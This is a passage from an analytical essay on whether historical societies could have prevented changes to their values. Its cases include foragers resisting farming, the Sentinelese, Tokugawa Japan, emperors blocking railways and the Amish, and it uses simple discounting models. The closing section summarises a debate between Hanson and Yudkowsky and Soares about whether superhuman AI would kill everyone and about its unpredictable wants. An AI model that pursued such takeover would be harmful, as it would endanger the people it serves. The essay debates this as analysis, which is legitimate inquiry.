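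Some scholars doubt that Aboriginal Australians refused farming at all. The archaeologist Peter White (2011) argued that some Australian societies would count as agricultural if the same evidence came from New Guinea. In northern Australia, people who dug up a yam often replanted the top. The anthropologist Norman Tindale described how a Cape York woman would scold the shoot and order it to grow a bigger tuber next time. Keen regards this as conserving a wild plant rather than farming, and cites Sutton and Walshe's finding that Aboriginal languages mostly lack words for gardening. Keen is probably right, but people who replanted yams knew how they grew, so ignorance doesn't explain why they had no gardens.

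Foraging as a full way of life ended there because settlers came, not because people changed their minds about planting. From the late 1800s, Europeans arrived for timber, minerals, pasture and pearls. Under an 1897 law, Queensland moved Aboriginal people into settlements, which missionaries ran at first. Rations gave officials control over the people living there. Some missions planted large gardens, but local people lost interest in them once they had stores and wages. A cyclone destroyed the garden at Edward River in 1964.

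Cape York people had changed some of their beliefs before then, adopting myths and rituals about heroes from the north along with the canoes and harpoons. A forager there who wanted his descendants to go on gathering wild food got what he wanted for more than a thousand years, unless he also wanted them to keep exactly the old ceremonies.

### The Andaman Islands

The foragers of the Andaman Islands, in the Bay of Bengal, resisted strangers rather than farming itself. Sailors long feared them because they attacked shipwrecked crews. In 1858 Britain founded a penal colony at Port Blair, and the next year the Great Andamanese, the largest group, attacked it with bows and arrows and lost. They had numbered in the thousands, but measles, syphilis and other diseases then killed most of them, and India's 1961 census counted 19.

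The Jarawa, who stayed in the forest and shot at intruders, fared better, and about 400 are alive today. In 1996 Indian doctors treated a Jarawa boy with a broken leg, and soon after he went home, members of his group began to visit nearby villages peacefully.

The Sentinelese, who live on their own island, still drive visitors away. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Portman, seized an elderly couple and four children there. The couple fell ill and died, and he sent the children back with gifts. This may be one reason the islanders are hostile, but no outsider speaks their language, so nobody can ask them. In 1991 some of them took coconuts from visiting Indian anthropologists, but India stopped such visits a few years later, partly for fear of spreading disease. The islanders killed two fishermen who drifted ashore in 2006 and an American missionary in 2018.

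Nobody can say whether Sentinelese values have changed. The Sentinelese make arrowheads from the iron of wrecked ships, so they don't reject everything foreign. We also can't say they rejected farming, because they may know almost nothing about it.

The Sentinelese can drive off fishermen with arrows, but they could not stop a navy. They keep their island because India, under a 1956 regulation, forbids outsiders to land and patrols the surrounding waters. The Great Andamanese fought just as bravely against a government that wanted their land, and they lost. Attitudes to conquest in industrial societies changed between 1858 and 1956, and that change now protects the Sentinelese from those societies.

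### Tokugawa Japan

The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who governed Japan from 1603 to 1868, came to power after more than a century of civil war. In the 1630s they forbade Japanese people to travel abroad, on pain of death, and in 1639 they expelled the Portuguese. They let the Dutch trade only from a small artificial island in Nagasaki harbor, though trade continued with China, Korea and the Ryukyu Islands. Their main stated reason was Christianity, which they thought taught people to obey a foreign god before their own lords. A revolt in 1637, in which many rebels were Christians, strengthened this fear.

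Foreign trade could also enrich the regime's rivals. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) interprets the limits on trade as calculated conservatism that helped the regime last. But many people besides the shogun benefited from peace, so the policy may have served their interests as well as his.

In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that the Japanese had more guns than any European country by the late sixteenth century, and then deliberately went back to the sword. In his account, samurai disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained warrior, and they valued swords as symbols of honor. The government concentrated gunmaking in a few places, required licenses and ordered fewer and fewer guns. Perrin, who was thinking about nuclear weapons, took this as proof that a society can give up an advanced technology.

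Historians of Japan have raised serious doubts about this. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), showed that villagers kept large numbers of guns to protect their crops from boar and deer. Lords also kept guns in their armories. After 1638 Japan had no major wars for over two centuries, so its armies had little need for new weapons. The shoguns did control guns, but Perrin's case is better evidence that peace reduced demand for them than that a whole society rejected them on principle. Still, rebellious villagers seldom used their guns against people before the nineteenth century, which suggests that custom restrained them as well as law.

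Japanese values changed even while the country was largely closed to foreigners. Official doctrine placed merchants at the bottom of society, but they grew rich, and in Osaka and Edo they supported plays and novels about money and love. In 1720 the shogun relaxed the ban on foreign books, and by 1774 Japanese doctors had translated a Dutch anatomy text. Some Christians kept their faith in secret for more than two centuries without priests, until a group of them approached a French priest in Nagasaki in 1865. By then their prayers had changed too, after generations of believers had memorized and recited words that few of them understood.

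Japan's policy of isolation ended under foreign pressure. Britain's defeat of China in 1842 had alarmed Japan's leaders, and in 1853 American warships arrived to demand trade. After 1868 a new government copied foreign factories to build up industry and defend the country's independence, though many of its leaders had once wanted to expel the foreigners. It also abolished the lords' domains, favored a small group of wealthy business families and adopted a constitution that left an oligarchy in control.

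### Emperors against railways

The Habsburg emperor Francis I ruled much of central Europe from 1792 to 1835. He and his officials feared that factories would create a class of workers who spread revolutionary ideas. Acemoglu and Robinson quote him rejecting plans for a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". In Russia, Nicholas I, who became tsar in 1825 amid an officers' revolt, had similar fears about industrial workers, railways and education.

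Acemoglu and Robinson built a model of why a ruler might block growth that would increase his own income. The ruler takes a share of what the country produces and gets nothing if someone replaces him. He can allow a technology that multiplies output by α at no cost. But the technology also unsettles society and may strengthen his rivals. In the simplest version, he allows it if

α(1/2 + μ) ≥ 1/2 + γμ − (α − 1)

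where μ measures how secure he is and γ, which is greater than 1, measures how much more secure he is if nothing changes. The expression in brackets on the left is his chance of keeping power if he allows the technology, and the whole right side is his chance if he blocks it. Neither chance can exceed 1. The term α − 1 lowers the second chance because people have more reason to replace a ruler who denies them a useful technology.

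Suppose that the technology raises output by a tenth, so that α = 1.1, and that γ = 2.

| Ruler | Chance of keeping power if he allows it | Chance if he blocks it | Expected payoff if he allows it | Expected payoff if he blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure (μ = 0) | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Fairly secure (μ = 0.2) | 70% | 80% | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Very secure (μ = 0.5) | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 |

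A ruler blocks the technology only if he is fairly secure. An insecure ruler needs the popularity that growth brings, and a very secure ruler has no fear of losing power. A ruler has more reason to block the technology if he also has income from land that he would lose along with his power.

A foreign threat can lead the fairly secure ruler to allow a technology he would otherwise block. If he has an 88 percent chance of avoiding conquest with the technology and an 80 percent chance without it, his expected payoff is about 0.68 from allowing it and 0.64 from blocking it.

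Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that British landowners tolerated factories because they felt secure, and many had investments in trade. The Russian and Austrian emperors were powerful enough to obstruct industry but did not feel safe. Acemoglu and Robinson call this interpretation speculative, and its weakness is that nobody has measured how secure each ruler felt except by looking at what he did. They cite estimates that manufacturing per person in 1860 was about a sixth of Britain's level in Austria-Hungary and an eighth in Russia. But Spain and Italy were no further ahead than Austria-Hungary, so other causes may also have slowed growth.

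Nicholas was also less hostile to railways than he would have to be to fit the model. Acemoglu and Robinson write that Russia built only one line during his reign, but a short line opened outside St. Petersburg in 1837, and the line from St. Petersburg to Moscow opened in 1851. Nicholas himself ordered the Moscow line, over the objections of some of his ministers.

Russia's policy changed after it lost the Crimean War in 1856. Alexander II freed the serfs and promoted railways because he saw that a backward country was vulnerable. Austria's policy changed after the revolution of 1848, which broke out even though Francis and his successors had spent half a century trying to prevent one. Limiting the number of factories had not kept out new ideas, which also came through books, universities and armies. Many of the officers who rebelled in Russia in 1825 had seen western Europe during the war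 against Napoleon. But Russia's rulers had reason to fear industry, since workers in the new industrial cities played a large part in the revolution of 1905.

### The Amish

The Amish, a Christian community in North America, aim at *Gelassenheit*, a humble yielding to God and to one another, and they judge a technology largely by how it would affect that aim. The sociologist Donald Kraybill described their reasoning in *The Riddle of Amish Culture* (1989). Most Amish may ride in a car but not own one, because car owners could easily live far apart. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, they banned telephones from their homes around 1910 but later accepted shared telephones in sheds outside. Many Amish farmers there use engines to power machinery at the barn but horses to pull machinery in the field.

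Amish rules about technology make sense as a way to prevent value change, though they can seem arbitrary to outsiders. For example, the Amish think that someone who can call a friend whenever he likes will visit his neighbors less, and may come to care less about them. They don't think the telephone itself is evil. They try to control which technology people use so that their descendants will keep the same values.

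Each congregation, usually 20 to 40 households, decides separately. Its baptized members affirm its rules before communion twice a year. A member who persistently breaks them may be shunned, which means others refuse to eat or do business with him. People join as young adults, so those who never join can usually leave without being shunned.

Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts the Amish population at about 421,200 in June 2026, up from perhaps 6,000 in 1900. Families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 percent of the children join the church. If each couple has five children and 85 percent of them stay, the next generation has 4.25 members for every two parents. If only half stayed, it would still have 2.5. The Amish have therefore grown because they have large families as well as because most of their children stay.

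Suppose 85 percent of each Amish generation stays in the church, and those who leave have as many children as those who stay. After ten generations, only about a fifth of a founder's descendants would be Amish. That would please a founder who wanted a thriving church, but not one who wanted all his descendants to belong to it.

The high retention rate is good evidence that most members accept the rules, but leaving is not easy. Amish children normally leave school after eighth grade, which limits the jobs they can get elsewhere, and those who leave the community may lose much of their daily contact with their families. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court exempted Amish parents from having to send their children to high school. Justice William Douglas partly dissented because he thought the children should have a say.

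Amish life has also changed. Many men now work in shops and construction rather than on farms, and some families have become much richer than others as a result. This has probably affected what people admire. But the Amish still travel by horse and buggy, and even those who sell furniture to tourists have kept the central commitments to adult baptism, nonviolence and separation from the world.

### Shared values or a ruler's power?

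An Amish carpenter who does without a car gives up a convenience for something he says he values. When Francis refused a railway, his subjects bore most of the burden. Both were resisting change, but Francis's decision is weak evidence of whether his society had reason, by its own values, to prevent industry.

The two motives are easiest to tell apart when a change stops threatening rulers. In eastern Prussia, the landowning Junkers opposed factories in the early nineteenth century because they feared socialism. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, they became much friendlier to industry after they had allied with industrialists, gained a strong position in the new parliamentary system and won protection for their crops. These gains would not have reassured them if they had thought factory life wicked.

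A change of policy after military defeat is more ambiguous. A tsar who builds railways because he fears invasion may be protecting his throne, but his subjects would also suffer under foreign rule. Foragers who cared only about their shared customs could likewise have planted crops to feed more fighters.

Rulers and subjects also agreed about some things. In September 1848 the Austrian parliament abolished the labor that peasants owed their landlords, and many peasants then lost interest in the revolution. They had wanted forced labor to end, but most still revered the emperor and went to church. A Habsburg peasant might reasonably have welcomed the policy that kept his children devout and hated the one that kept him working on someone else's land, though Francis defended both as parts of a single order.

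A small community's resistance to change can also protect privilege. Hunter and colleagues note that men largely controlled sacred ritual in Aboriginal societies, while women gathered most of the staple foods. Only men can become Amish ministers, although women vote on church matters. Agreement in such communities is still much better evidence of shared values than an emperor's order, because members have to follow the rules every day, and many rules restrict leaders as much as anyone else.

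### When people keep their livelihood but change their minds

The Hadza of Tanzania show how contact with markets can change what people want even while they go on foraging. In an experiment published in 2014, which Svizzero and Tisdell discuss, Coren Apicella and colleagues gave Hadza people small items such as lighters and offered to swap them for equivalent ones. People in isolated camps swapped about half the time, as expected if they didn't care which one they had. People with more contact with markets swapped only about a quarter of the time, apparently because they had become attached to the items by owning them.

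Svizzero and Tisdell suggest that contact with farmers could have made prehistoric foragers value possessions in the same way, which would have made them more willing to farm. This goes far beyond the experiment, because people who want to keep a lighter may not want to own a field. But if they are right, a band that traded with a village but refused to farm might still have raised children who disliked its sharing rules.

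### Who survived

People who resisted and failed are much harder to study than those who succeeded. Svizzero and Tisdell cite an estimate that hunter-gatherers made up 0.001 percent of the world's population in 2000, or about 60,000 people. Anthropologists have learned most of what they know about foragers' reasons from groups that lasted long enough for anthropologists to meet them, because most of the others are known mainly from tools and bones.

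Looking only at the societies that survived can make a strategy seem more effective than it was. Suppose 1,000 bands tried to keep farming out, half of them had strict rules against planting, and the rules made no difference. If 10 bands survived, about 5 would have had strict rules, and a visitor might credit the rules for their survival. To see the mistake, the visitor would need to know that about 495 bands with the same rules had disappeared.

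The Amish record has a similar bias. Elizabethtown College counts only groups that travel by horse and buggy, so a congregation that takes up cars drops out of the figures. In the nineteenth century, about two thirds of Amish congregations in North America took a more liberal path, and most of these eventually merged with the Mennonites. The Amish who remained in Europe also merged with their neighbors, the last congregation in 1937. The people outsiders now think of as Amish descend mainly from the North American minority that rejected the more liberal path.

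Among the societies that did last, isolation helped most often. The sea protected the Sentinelese, the people of Cape York and the Tokugawa regime, at least until stronger ships arrived. Other groups isolated themselves. Svizzero and Tisdell report that many South American groups took up mobile foraging after the European conquest to make themselves harder to exploit. Some historians think that the Mikea of Madagascar moved into the forest partly to escape the demands of kings. On these accounts, both gave up much or all of their farming to avoid the kind of ruler that farming had made possible.

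The Sentinelese now also have a state that protects them, as do the Amish. American courts and Congress have exempted the Amish from some schooling and from Social Security taxes. These protections give small groups something like the defensive advantage that Assadi lists among his three conditions, but only as long as a more powerful society chooses to provide it.

The Amish also have rules that most members accept, which is why they can keep their way of life within sight of highways and power lines. The Habsburg and Russian emperors had no such agreement about industry, and they resisted it for the shortest time. But accepted rules do not stop invaders. The people of Cape York had them too, and ranchers and miners still moved onto their land.

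## Would prevention have been worth its price by the society's own standards?

Even a society with a real chance of preventing later value change had to decide, by the values it was trying to keep, whether the attempt was worth what it would have to give up. The Amish do without cars and high school, and most of them seem to think the sacrifice is worth it. Tokugawa Japan's long isolation left it with outdated guns when American steamships arrived.

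### The condition

A society has reason to try if the chance of success, times the gain from keeping its values, is greater than the cost of trying:

p × (K − L) > C

Here K is how good the future would be if the society kept its values, and L is how good it would be if they changed, both judged by the society's present values. C is what the society loses by trying, whether or not the attempt works, such as fighters killed or harvests given up. The factor p is how much the attempt raises the chance that the values survive. On an island that no farmer can reach, p may be small for a rule against planting, because foraging would probably continue without the rule.

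Assadi defines a problem's tractability almost the same way as p, as the risk if nobody makes an effort minus the risk if people make the best effort they reasonably can. He expects this difference to be small for changes caused by competition, because people's decisions affect history less when competition determines more of it. Foragers with farming neighbors were in this position. The facts that gave them good reason to be afraid also made resistance less likely to work.

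People can easily overestimate K by assuming that prevention would leave their present life unchanged. Suppose a farming people score that life at 100 and the industrial future at 60, so keeping industry out seems to gain them 40. To do it, they would have to search travelers and punish inventors, and their craftsmen might stop improving ploughs for fear of the law. Life in the preserved society might then score only 85. If there is also a 30 percent chance that a richer neighbor conquers them and leaves them with a life worth 10, K is 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 10, or 62.5, and the gain is 2.5 rather than 40. With a p of 0.2, the expected gain falls from 8 to 0.5, so an attempt that sacrifices 5 points would be a bad mistake even though it seemed worthwhile on the first estimate.

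Enforcement would have done more harm to foragers than to farmers, judged by each society's own values. A farming people who already honored rank might not have minded another official. A foraging band that mocked anyone who gave orders could use mockery to stop its young people from planting. If that failed, it would have had to give someone the power to punish them, and such power was much of what it had to fear from farming. Some peoples of the Great Plains gave a police force authority only during the buffalo hunt, so foragers could sometimes limit such power, but a ban on planting would have had to last all year.

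The risk of conquest is also hard to reduce without putting the society's values at risk. The economist Bryan Caplan described a version of this dilemma in Econlib's *What the Future* (2005). A totalitarian state survives only if each set of leaders hands power to successors who still believe in it. As long as freer states exist, it must either expose those successors to outside influences that may destroy their faith or fall dangerously behind its rivals. The Russian officers who rebelled in 1825 after seeing western Europe are an example. Caplan feared that a world government would remove the dilemma, because it would have no rivals. No forager band or farming kingdom could have escaped that way, so each had to accept some risk of falling behind its rivals and some risk that outside influences would change its values.

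### How much do distant descendants count?

Prevention mostly benefits people who are not yet born, so whether it was worthwhile depends heavily on how much a society cares about them. If each generation counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the generation living n generations from now has a weight of 0.9ⁿ. The second column of weights assumes that people care a little more about their descendants.

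| Change complete after | Weight at 0.9 per generation | Weight at 0.99 per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 6 generations (150 years) | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| 40 generations (1,000 years) | 0.015 | 0.67 |
| 80 generations (2,000 years) | 0.0002 | 0.45 |
| 200 generations (5,000 years) | less than a billionth | 0.13 |

An English farmer of 1700 was about six generations from the factory cities of 1850. The first people to sow barley were at least 40 generations from lasting inequality in most places, and about 200 from the first kings. If we take 80 generations as a middling figure for the foragers, and each generation counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, farmers facing industry had about 2,400 times as much reason to act as foragers facing farming, assuming the loss, the chance of success and the sacrifice required were the same. With a weight of 0.99, they had only about twice as much.

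The larger figure, 2,400, also depends on the whole loss arriving at once, when the change is complete. If the loss builds up evenly instead, early generations bear part of it, and their share counts heavily. At a weight of 0.9 per generation, a loss that grows evenly over 80 generations and then stays has about 11 percent of the weight it would have if it came in full today. A loss that grows over six generations has about 70 percent, so the farmers have only six times as much reason to act as the foragers. Which calculation fits depends on whether the foragers minded the harder work and sicker children that came soon after farming began, or the kings who came later.

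Discounting also shrinks the benefits that come late. A farmer of 1700 who discounted later generations this way would give people in the slums of the 1840s a little over half the weight of his own generation, and people born around 1950, when nearly every English child survived, about a third. He would have had more reason to act than the foragers, but that doesn't determine whether he should have supported or opposed industry.

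Many societies would have rejected the assumption that distant descendants count for less. The family of Confucius has kept a genealogy for about 80 generations. At a weight of 0.9 per generation, Confucius should have cared about today's head of the family 0.0002 times as much as he cared about his contemporaries, and few people who burned incense to him would have agreed. Deuteronomy promises that God will keep faith for a thousand generations with those who love him. John Adams's warning about starting America's institutions badly makes little sense unless distant generations matter.

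Someone who cares more about closer kin can still care as much about distant generations of descendants as about near ones. A grandchild is half as closely related to a person as a child is, but if each descendant raises two children, there are twice as many grandchildren as children, and total relatedness stays the same in every generation. So a man who wanted his line to continue could care little about any particular great-great-grandchild and still care about all of them together as much as about his children.

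Many people who talked about eternity still cut down forests that their grandchildren would need. This may partly reflect doubt that they could influence their distant descendants at all, rather than indifference to them. That doubt should be counted in p, the probability that prevention would work. Counting it again by giving those descendants a lower weight would make prevention look less worthwhile than it was.

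Timeless duties don't fit well into a calculation that discounts the future. Someone who believes that people must always feed the dead may think neglect just as wicked in 80 generations as tomorrow. But he may also think that each generation answers for its own conduct, as the prophet Ezekiel taught when he denied that a son bears his father's guilt. If his duty is only to feed his own ancestors, he has no reason to give up a harvest to make sure that strangers feed theirs 2,000 years later. He does have a reason if his duty is to see that the rites never end, and discounting would completely misrepresent that duty.

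If foragers did not discount the future, a loss of 1 unit in each of 400 generations would add up to 400 units, and a 1 percent chance of avoiding it would justify giving up 4 units. But one band's chance of keeping the whole world from farming was far below 1 percent, because people elsewhere took it up independently. So foragers who cared equally about every generation had reason to give up a great deal for guaranteed success, but very probably not for an attempt so unlikely to work.

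### Does it matter how fast the change comes?

According to Lantz's paraphrase, Aaronson thought the rate of change mattered most. He accepted gradual change, but an abrupt takeover troubled him, partly because it gives people much less chance to influence what replaces them. He also appealed to continuity. He shares almost no interests with his two-year-old self, but he identifies with himself at 30, and at 30 he could identify with himself at 20, and so on back.

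By this standard too, farmers had more to fear from industry than early foragers had from farming. At the usual growth rates, a farming economy grows by less than 2 percent in 25 years, while an industrial one more than triples. Hanson (2012), commenting on the paper *Intelligence Explosion*, argued that accelerating change increases conflict between generations, which connects growth to value change, though the two are not the same. For the foragers of Denmark, however, farming was as abrupt as anything in the industrial era, because newcomers brought it.

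Aaronson's point about influence is good, because a slow change leaves time to notice and correct a mistake. His point about continuity is less convincing, because a two-year-old, unlike the foragers who mocked would-be chiefs, has no considered views for his older self to betray.

A simple example shows when people should refuse even a small first step. Suppose each generation can take a step that adds 3 points to its descendants' prosperity but moves their values 1 unit away from its own. People object to this distance in proportion to its square, so large differences bother them far more than small ones. The founders then score the nth generation's life at 3n − n², compared with no change.

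| Generation | Prosperity | Distance penalty | Founders' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 16 | −4 |
| 10 | 30 | 100 | −70 |

Each generation gains 2 points from its own next step, so a generation that looks no further will take that step. But the founders would want the steps to stop after the first or second. If they expect every later generation to take another step, they should refuse even the first, as long as they give each generation more than half the weight of the one before.

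The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied this kind of refusal in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012). In their model, today's arrangement determines who has the power to choose tomorrow's. Members who look far enough ahead may turn down a small improvement because the people it empowers would then make further changes. In one example, an elite prefers constitutional monarchy to absolute monarchy, but keeps absolute monarchy because a constitution would give the middle class enough power to bring in democracy.

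A band of foragers could reason in the same way about a shared grain store. Suppose its present life is worth 10 units per generation, and life with a store run by a few trusted keepers is worth 12. After one generation the keepers would make themselves chiefs, and life under chiefs is worth only 4 to everyone else. If each generation counts δ times as much as the one before, refusing the store is worth 10 / (1 − δ), and accepting it is worth 12 + 4δ / (1 − δ). The band should refuse if δ is above one quarter. At δ = 0.9, refusing the store is worth 100 and accepting it is worth 48.

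Later stages can reverse the answer. Suppose chiefs would bring in a king, and the keepers would be worse off under a king than they are as keepers. If the keepers look far enough ahead, they won't become chiefs. The band can then safely accept the store, even though the possible end point is worse than when the sequence stopped at chiefs. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's analysis therefore doesn't support refusing every change that might lead to a bad one. Whether to refuse depends on who would hold power at each stage and what they would want.

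The model describes shifts in power among people whose preferences stay fixed. When values change, the society's own descendants take the next step, and nobody can bargain with them or get a promise from them before they are born. This makes the worry about later steps more serious, but the remedy is similar. A society can accept the first step if it can make the second difficult, for instance by giving every family a key to the grain store.

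The argument also requires foresight, which the first people to store grain lacked. It can be used to protect bad values as well as good ones. If Yudkowsky's abolitionists had foreseen interracial marriage, they could have used the argument to justify leaving people in slavery.

### Hanson on halting selection

If competition between groups drives value change, a society can permanently prevent that change only by ending the competition. Hanson (2021) argues in *On Evolved Values* that this would be too great a sacrifice. He expects that if selection continues for long enough, our descendants will simply and knowingly value having more descendants, because creatures with that goal can work out how to pursue it in any surroundings. Rules about who may reproduce would not prevent this. Selection would favor people who were good at influencing the government under a democratic world government,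 and people who were good at winning the ruler's approval under an autocrat.

Hanson sees only one way to prevent value change, which is to stop selection or slow it drastically. That would require a strong government over the whole civilization. He thinks such a civilization would probably decay, clinging to its old values while its influence fell further below what it might have been.

Hanson gives his evidence for decay in *Will World Government Rot?* (2021). Large software systems become so tangled that their owners eventually discard them. Legal codes grow more complex until someone like the emperor Justinian simplifies them. Older firms grow more slowly, though they are no more likely to die, and industries with only a few firms innovate less. Whole ecosystems and industries with many firms, in contrast, keep renewing themselves. Hanson doesn't claim to know which group a world government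 would belong to, though he clearly suspects it would decay.

States are a closer comparison than software. In 2023 Marten Scheffer and colleagues studied how long hundreds of premodern states lasted, and found that the risk of a state ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its founding and then leveled off. This supports Hanson's idea that states weaken with age. But those states had rivals, so we can't tell from the study what would happen to a state without them. A people's values can also outlast their state. Chinese families kept worshipping their ancestors through the fall of one dynasty after another.

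Stopping competition might not stop values from changing. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay on the blog Nothing Human, quotes Hanson's view that culture drifts into harmful habits unless it has enough variety and selection pressure. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he adds that weak government may have been a big reason past societies competed so much, and that stronger government could let their cultures drift further into dysfunction. If he is right, a world state that protected ancestor worship from every rival could still see it change from within, as priests lost interest or young people followed new fashions. Values also changed in Tokugawa Japan despite its isolation.

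Hanson's case against halting selection depends partly on treating lost influence as a loss in itself, and a society may not see it that way. A forager who wanted her grandchildren to share their food and bury their dead properly had no obvious reason to care what fraction of humanity did the same. *On Evolved Values* grants that people might be content to achieve their present values with the resources they have, as long as they accept that the future will contain fewer people like them.

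*Trying to understand Hanson's cultural drift argument*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks a similar question about his more recent warnings: from whose point of view is it bad if a culture dies out and a better-adapted one replaces it, since that is simply selection? Someone who appears to be Hanson replies that the loss is bad by the values of the people who hold the culture, so Romans who liked their culture should have wanted to prevent the empire's fall and its replacement by Christian culture. This reply answers the question by applying the own-values test. But under that test, influence matters only to the extent that Romans cared about it or needed it to protect something else. Romans did need it, because they had neighbors with armies. Many of them also took pride in ruling others, so for them Hanson's objection has force on both counts.

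Hanson makes a better argument with the example of a useful bridge. If people who build bridges for everyone leave fewer successors as a result, there will be fewer such people later, and he asks whether civilization is really better off. The answer depends on how much the builders care about the future. Suppose one community starts with 10 good deeds per generation, but its population and its deeds shrink by 5 percent each generation, while another does 8 and keeps its numbers. If each generation counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the first community's deeds are worth about 69 in total and the second's 80. At 0.8, the first community's are worth about 42 and the second's 40. People who want the deeds done and care a good deal about later generations therefore have reason to keep up their numbers, even if they don't value numbers in themselves.

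### Freeze, delay or protect a few values?

A society could try to freeze its whole way of life, delay change, or let most things change while protecting the few values it cared about most.

Caplan, in a passage that Assadi quotes, points out that rulers can apply a ban on all change more easily than a ban on only the changes that threaten them. Likewise, a band that couldn't tell which kinds of barley planting led to private fields could still recognize planting and ban all of it. But a ban on all change prevents every improvement along with every loss, and it preserves a society's mistakes as well as its wisdom. In Lantz's account, Hanson also warned that places that refuse change lose out to their competitors, so anyone short of a world ruler should be wary of locking in what they like.

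Delaying a lasting loss can be worth a lot to people who discount the future. If each generation counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, a delay of ten generations removes 65 percent of the loss's weight, and a delay of forty removes more than 98 percent. Foragers in Denmark kept farming out for about forty generations, which by this measure gave the first generation nearly all the value of permanent prevention. Hanson told Katja Grace that delay was unlikely to make a difference in the long run. He may be right, but people who discount at this rate give the long run very little weight.

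A society that counts all generations equally has less reason to delay unless it learns something in the meantime. Hanson doubted that waiting teaches people much. He said that if engineers in 1960 had spent twenty years thinking about computers before making any more, they probably wouldn't have come up with much, because people learn about many things by doing them. That is a fair objection to the whole world waiting at once, but a single country could have waited and watched what happened when Lancashire built mills. Waiting can also mean going without modern medicine and sanitation. Judging by the difference between historical and present child mortality rates, about 42 more children would die in each generation without them in a village with 100 births per generation.

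Protecting a few values usually asks less of a society. Here are some invented figures for a farming people who would welcome healthier children but fear that their descendants will neglect the dead:

| Policy | Gain if it works | Cost of trying | Worth trying if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep industry out forever | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Delay it | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Endow the rites and allow industry | 10 | 2 | 20% |

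People who hated nearly everything about industry would fill in the table differently. If keeping industry out were worth 100 to them, they should try even with an 11 percent chance of success.

The hard part is deciding what to protect. Hanson compared control over the future to a limited budget that people should spend carefully, and he said they have to choose how specific or general their aim should be. Someone might want a particular song to survive, or just hip hop, or music, or anything as difficult and expressive as music. He saw no principle for choosing where to stop. The farming people above could try to preserve rice on one grave, the custom of tending graves, or some form of gratitude to the dead. A more general aim is more likely to succeed, but the result will look less like what they loved.

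Some things are easy to keep because a new economy works about as well with them as without them. Hanson's examples include languages and the locations of cities. A weekly day of rest is slightly harder to keep. Observant Jews carried the Sabbath from the farmer era into the industrial one, although many immigrants to America lost their jobs in factories that worked on Saturdays because they observed it, and many others gave it up. Other values survive because they help the group that holds them grow. In a note added to *On Evolved Values*, Hanson accepts that people might find conditions in which having many descendants also serves other things they care about, though he thinks such conditions would be hard to maintain. The Amish seem to have found them, at least for now.

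For foragers, equality was probably the value most worth protecting and also one of the hardest to keep once land became scarce. But a band could plant gardens and still begin to protect equality by ridiculing boasters, sharing its stores and refusing to let anyone inherit a field. If its village then stayed fairly equal for a thousand years, as many did, a founder who cared about equality above all, and gave each generation 0.9 times the weight of the one before, would have had little reason to ask for more.

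## What does the past case imply for steering a large change today?

The first farming villages could ridicule boasters, but they didn't know that kings would come later. People today are debating a change before it happens. AI systems that can do most human work, and may come to hold much of the power, may change society as much as farming or industry did. Hanson thinks history should make us wary of trying to stop this change. He argues that if our ancestors had seen their future clearly, they would have prevented it, and we would not be here.

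### Hanson's argument

In 2023 Hanson argued on his blog that fear of AI is mostly fear of the future in general. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anthropologists have shown that culture can lead people to value very different things.
2. Over the past 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, about as fast as technology and the economy.
3. Within a century or so, technology and the economy will probably change more than fifty times faster than now.
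4. So our descendants will soon have values very different from ours, even without AI.
5. People in the past who really understood the changes ahead would probably have voted against most of them.
6. So anyone who opposes AI only because its values may differ from ours should also oppose most of human history and most of the human future.

If change were fifty times faster than today, someone who lived to eighty would see as much of it as now takes 4,000 years. By Hanson's rough figures, growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and almost 70-fold with industry, so another such jump would have precedents. But two cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and the most obvious cause of a third jump is machines that replace human workers. Without such machines, people would still need about twenty years to raise a child and could think no faster. The fourth step may hold over thousands of years,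 but it is much less certain for the next hundred.

The fifth step is partly right. Mobile foragers would probably have voted against kingdoms, but a peasant woman who had buried three children might have voted for industry. Hanson's example is nuclear energy. He thinks the public pictured it unusually vividly fifty years ago and rejected it. Lantz paraphrases Aaronson as telling him that some of the most thoughtful people of the 1970s wanted to stop nuclear power because they thought it threatened human survival, and that stopping it endangered humanity instead. If Aaronson is right, these people made a mistake by their own values, because they wanted safety but had the facts wrong. That is a reason to check the facts before preventing something, but it doesn't show that people should accept a future they would still hate once they had the facts right.

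In the 2023 post, Hanson also credits progress partly to people's ignorance of where it was leading. But in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, also from 2023, he blames the fear of AI partly on prejudice against metal minds and partly on a fear of change that ignorance makes worse. Both claims could be true if people who know a little about the future fear it more than those who know nothing or who understand it fully. If so, people's current fear is poor evidence of how they would vote if they understood AI well.

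Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) reaches the sixth step by a different argument. It reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In Hanson's paraphrase, they hold that knowing how a mind was trained tells us little about what it will want once it is powerful. For example, nobody could easily have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception. They also argue that a powerful AI would kill us to get most of the things it might want, and that it probably wouldn't be happy afterwards or embody anything else of value.

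Hanson objected that this proves far too much, because selection and training shape human descendants too. If we divide these changed descendants in any way into a small group that we count as ours and a much larger one, the same reasoning implies that the larger group will kill the smaller. He also doubted that joy is rare, that training tells us nothing about later wants, and that people can influence AI only at the start. People might have a long time to watch how AIs behave and reward the ones they like.

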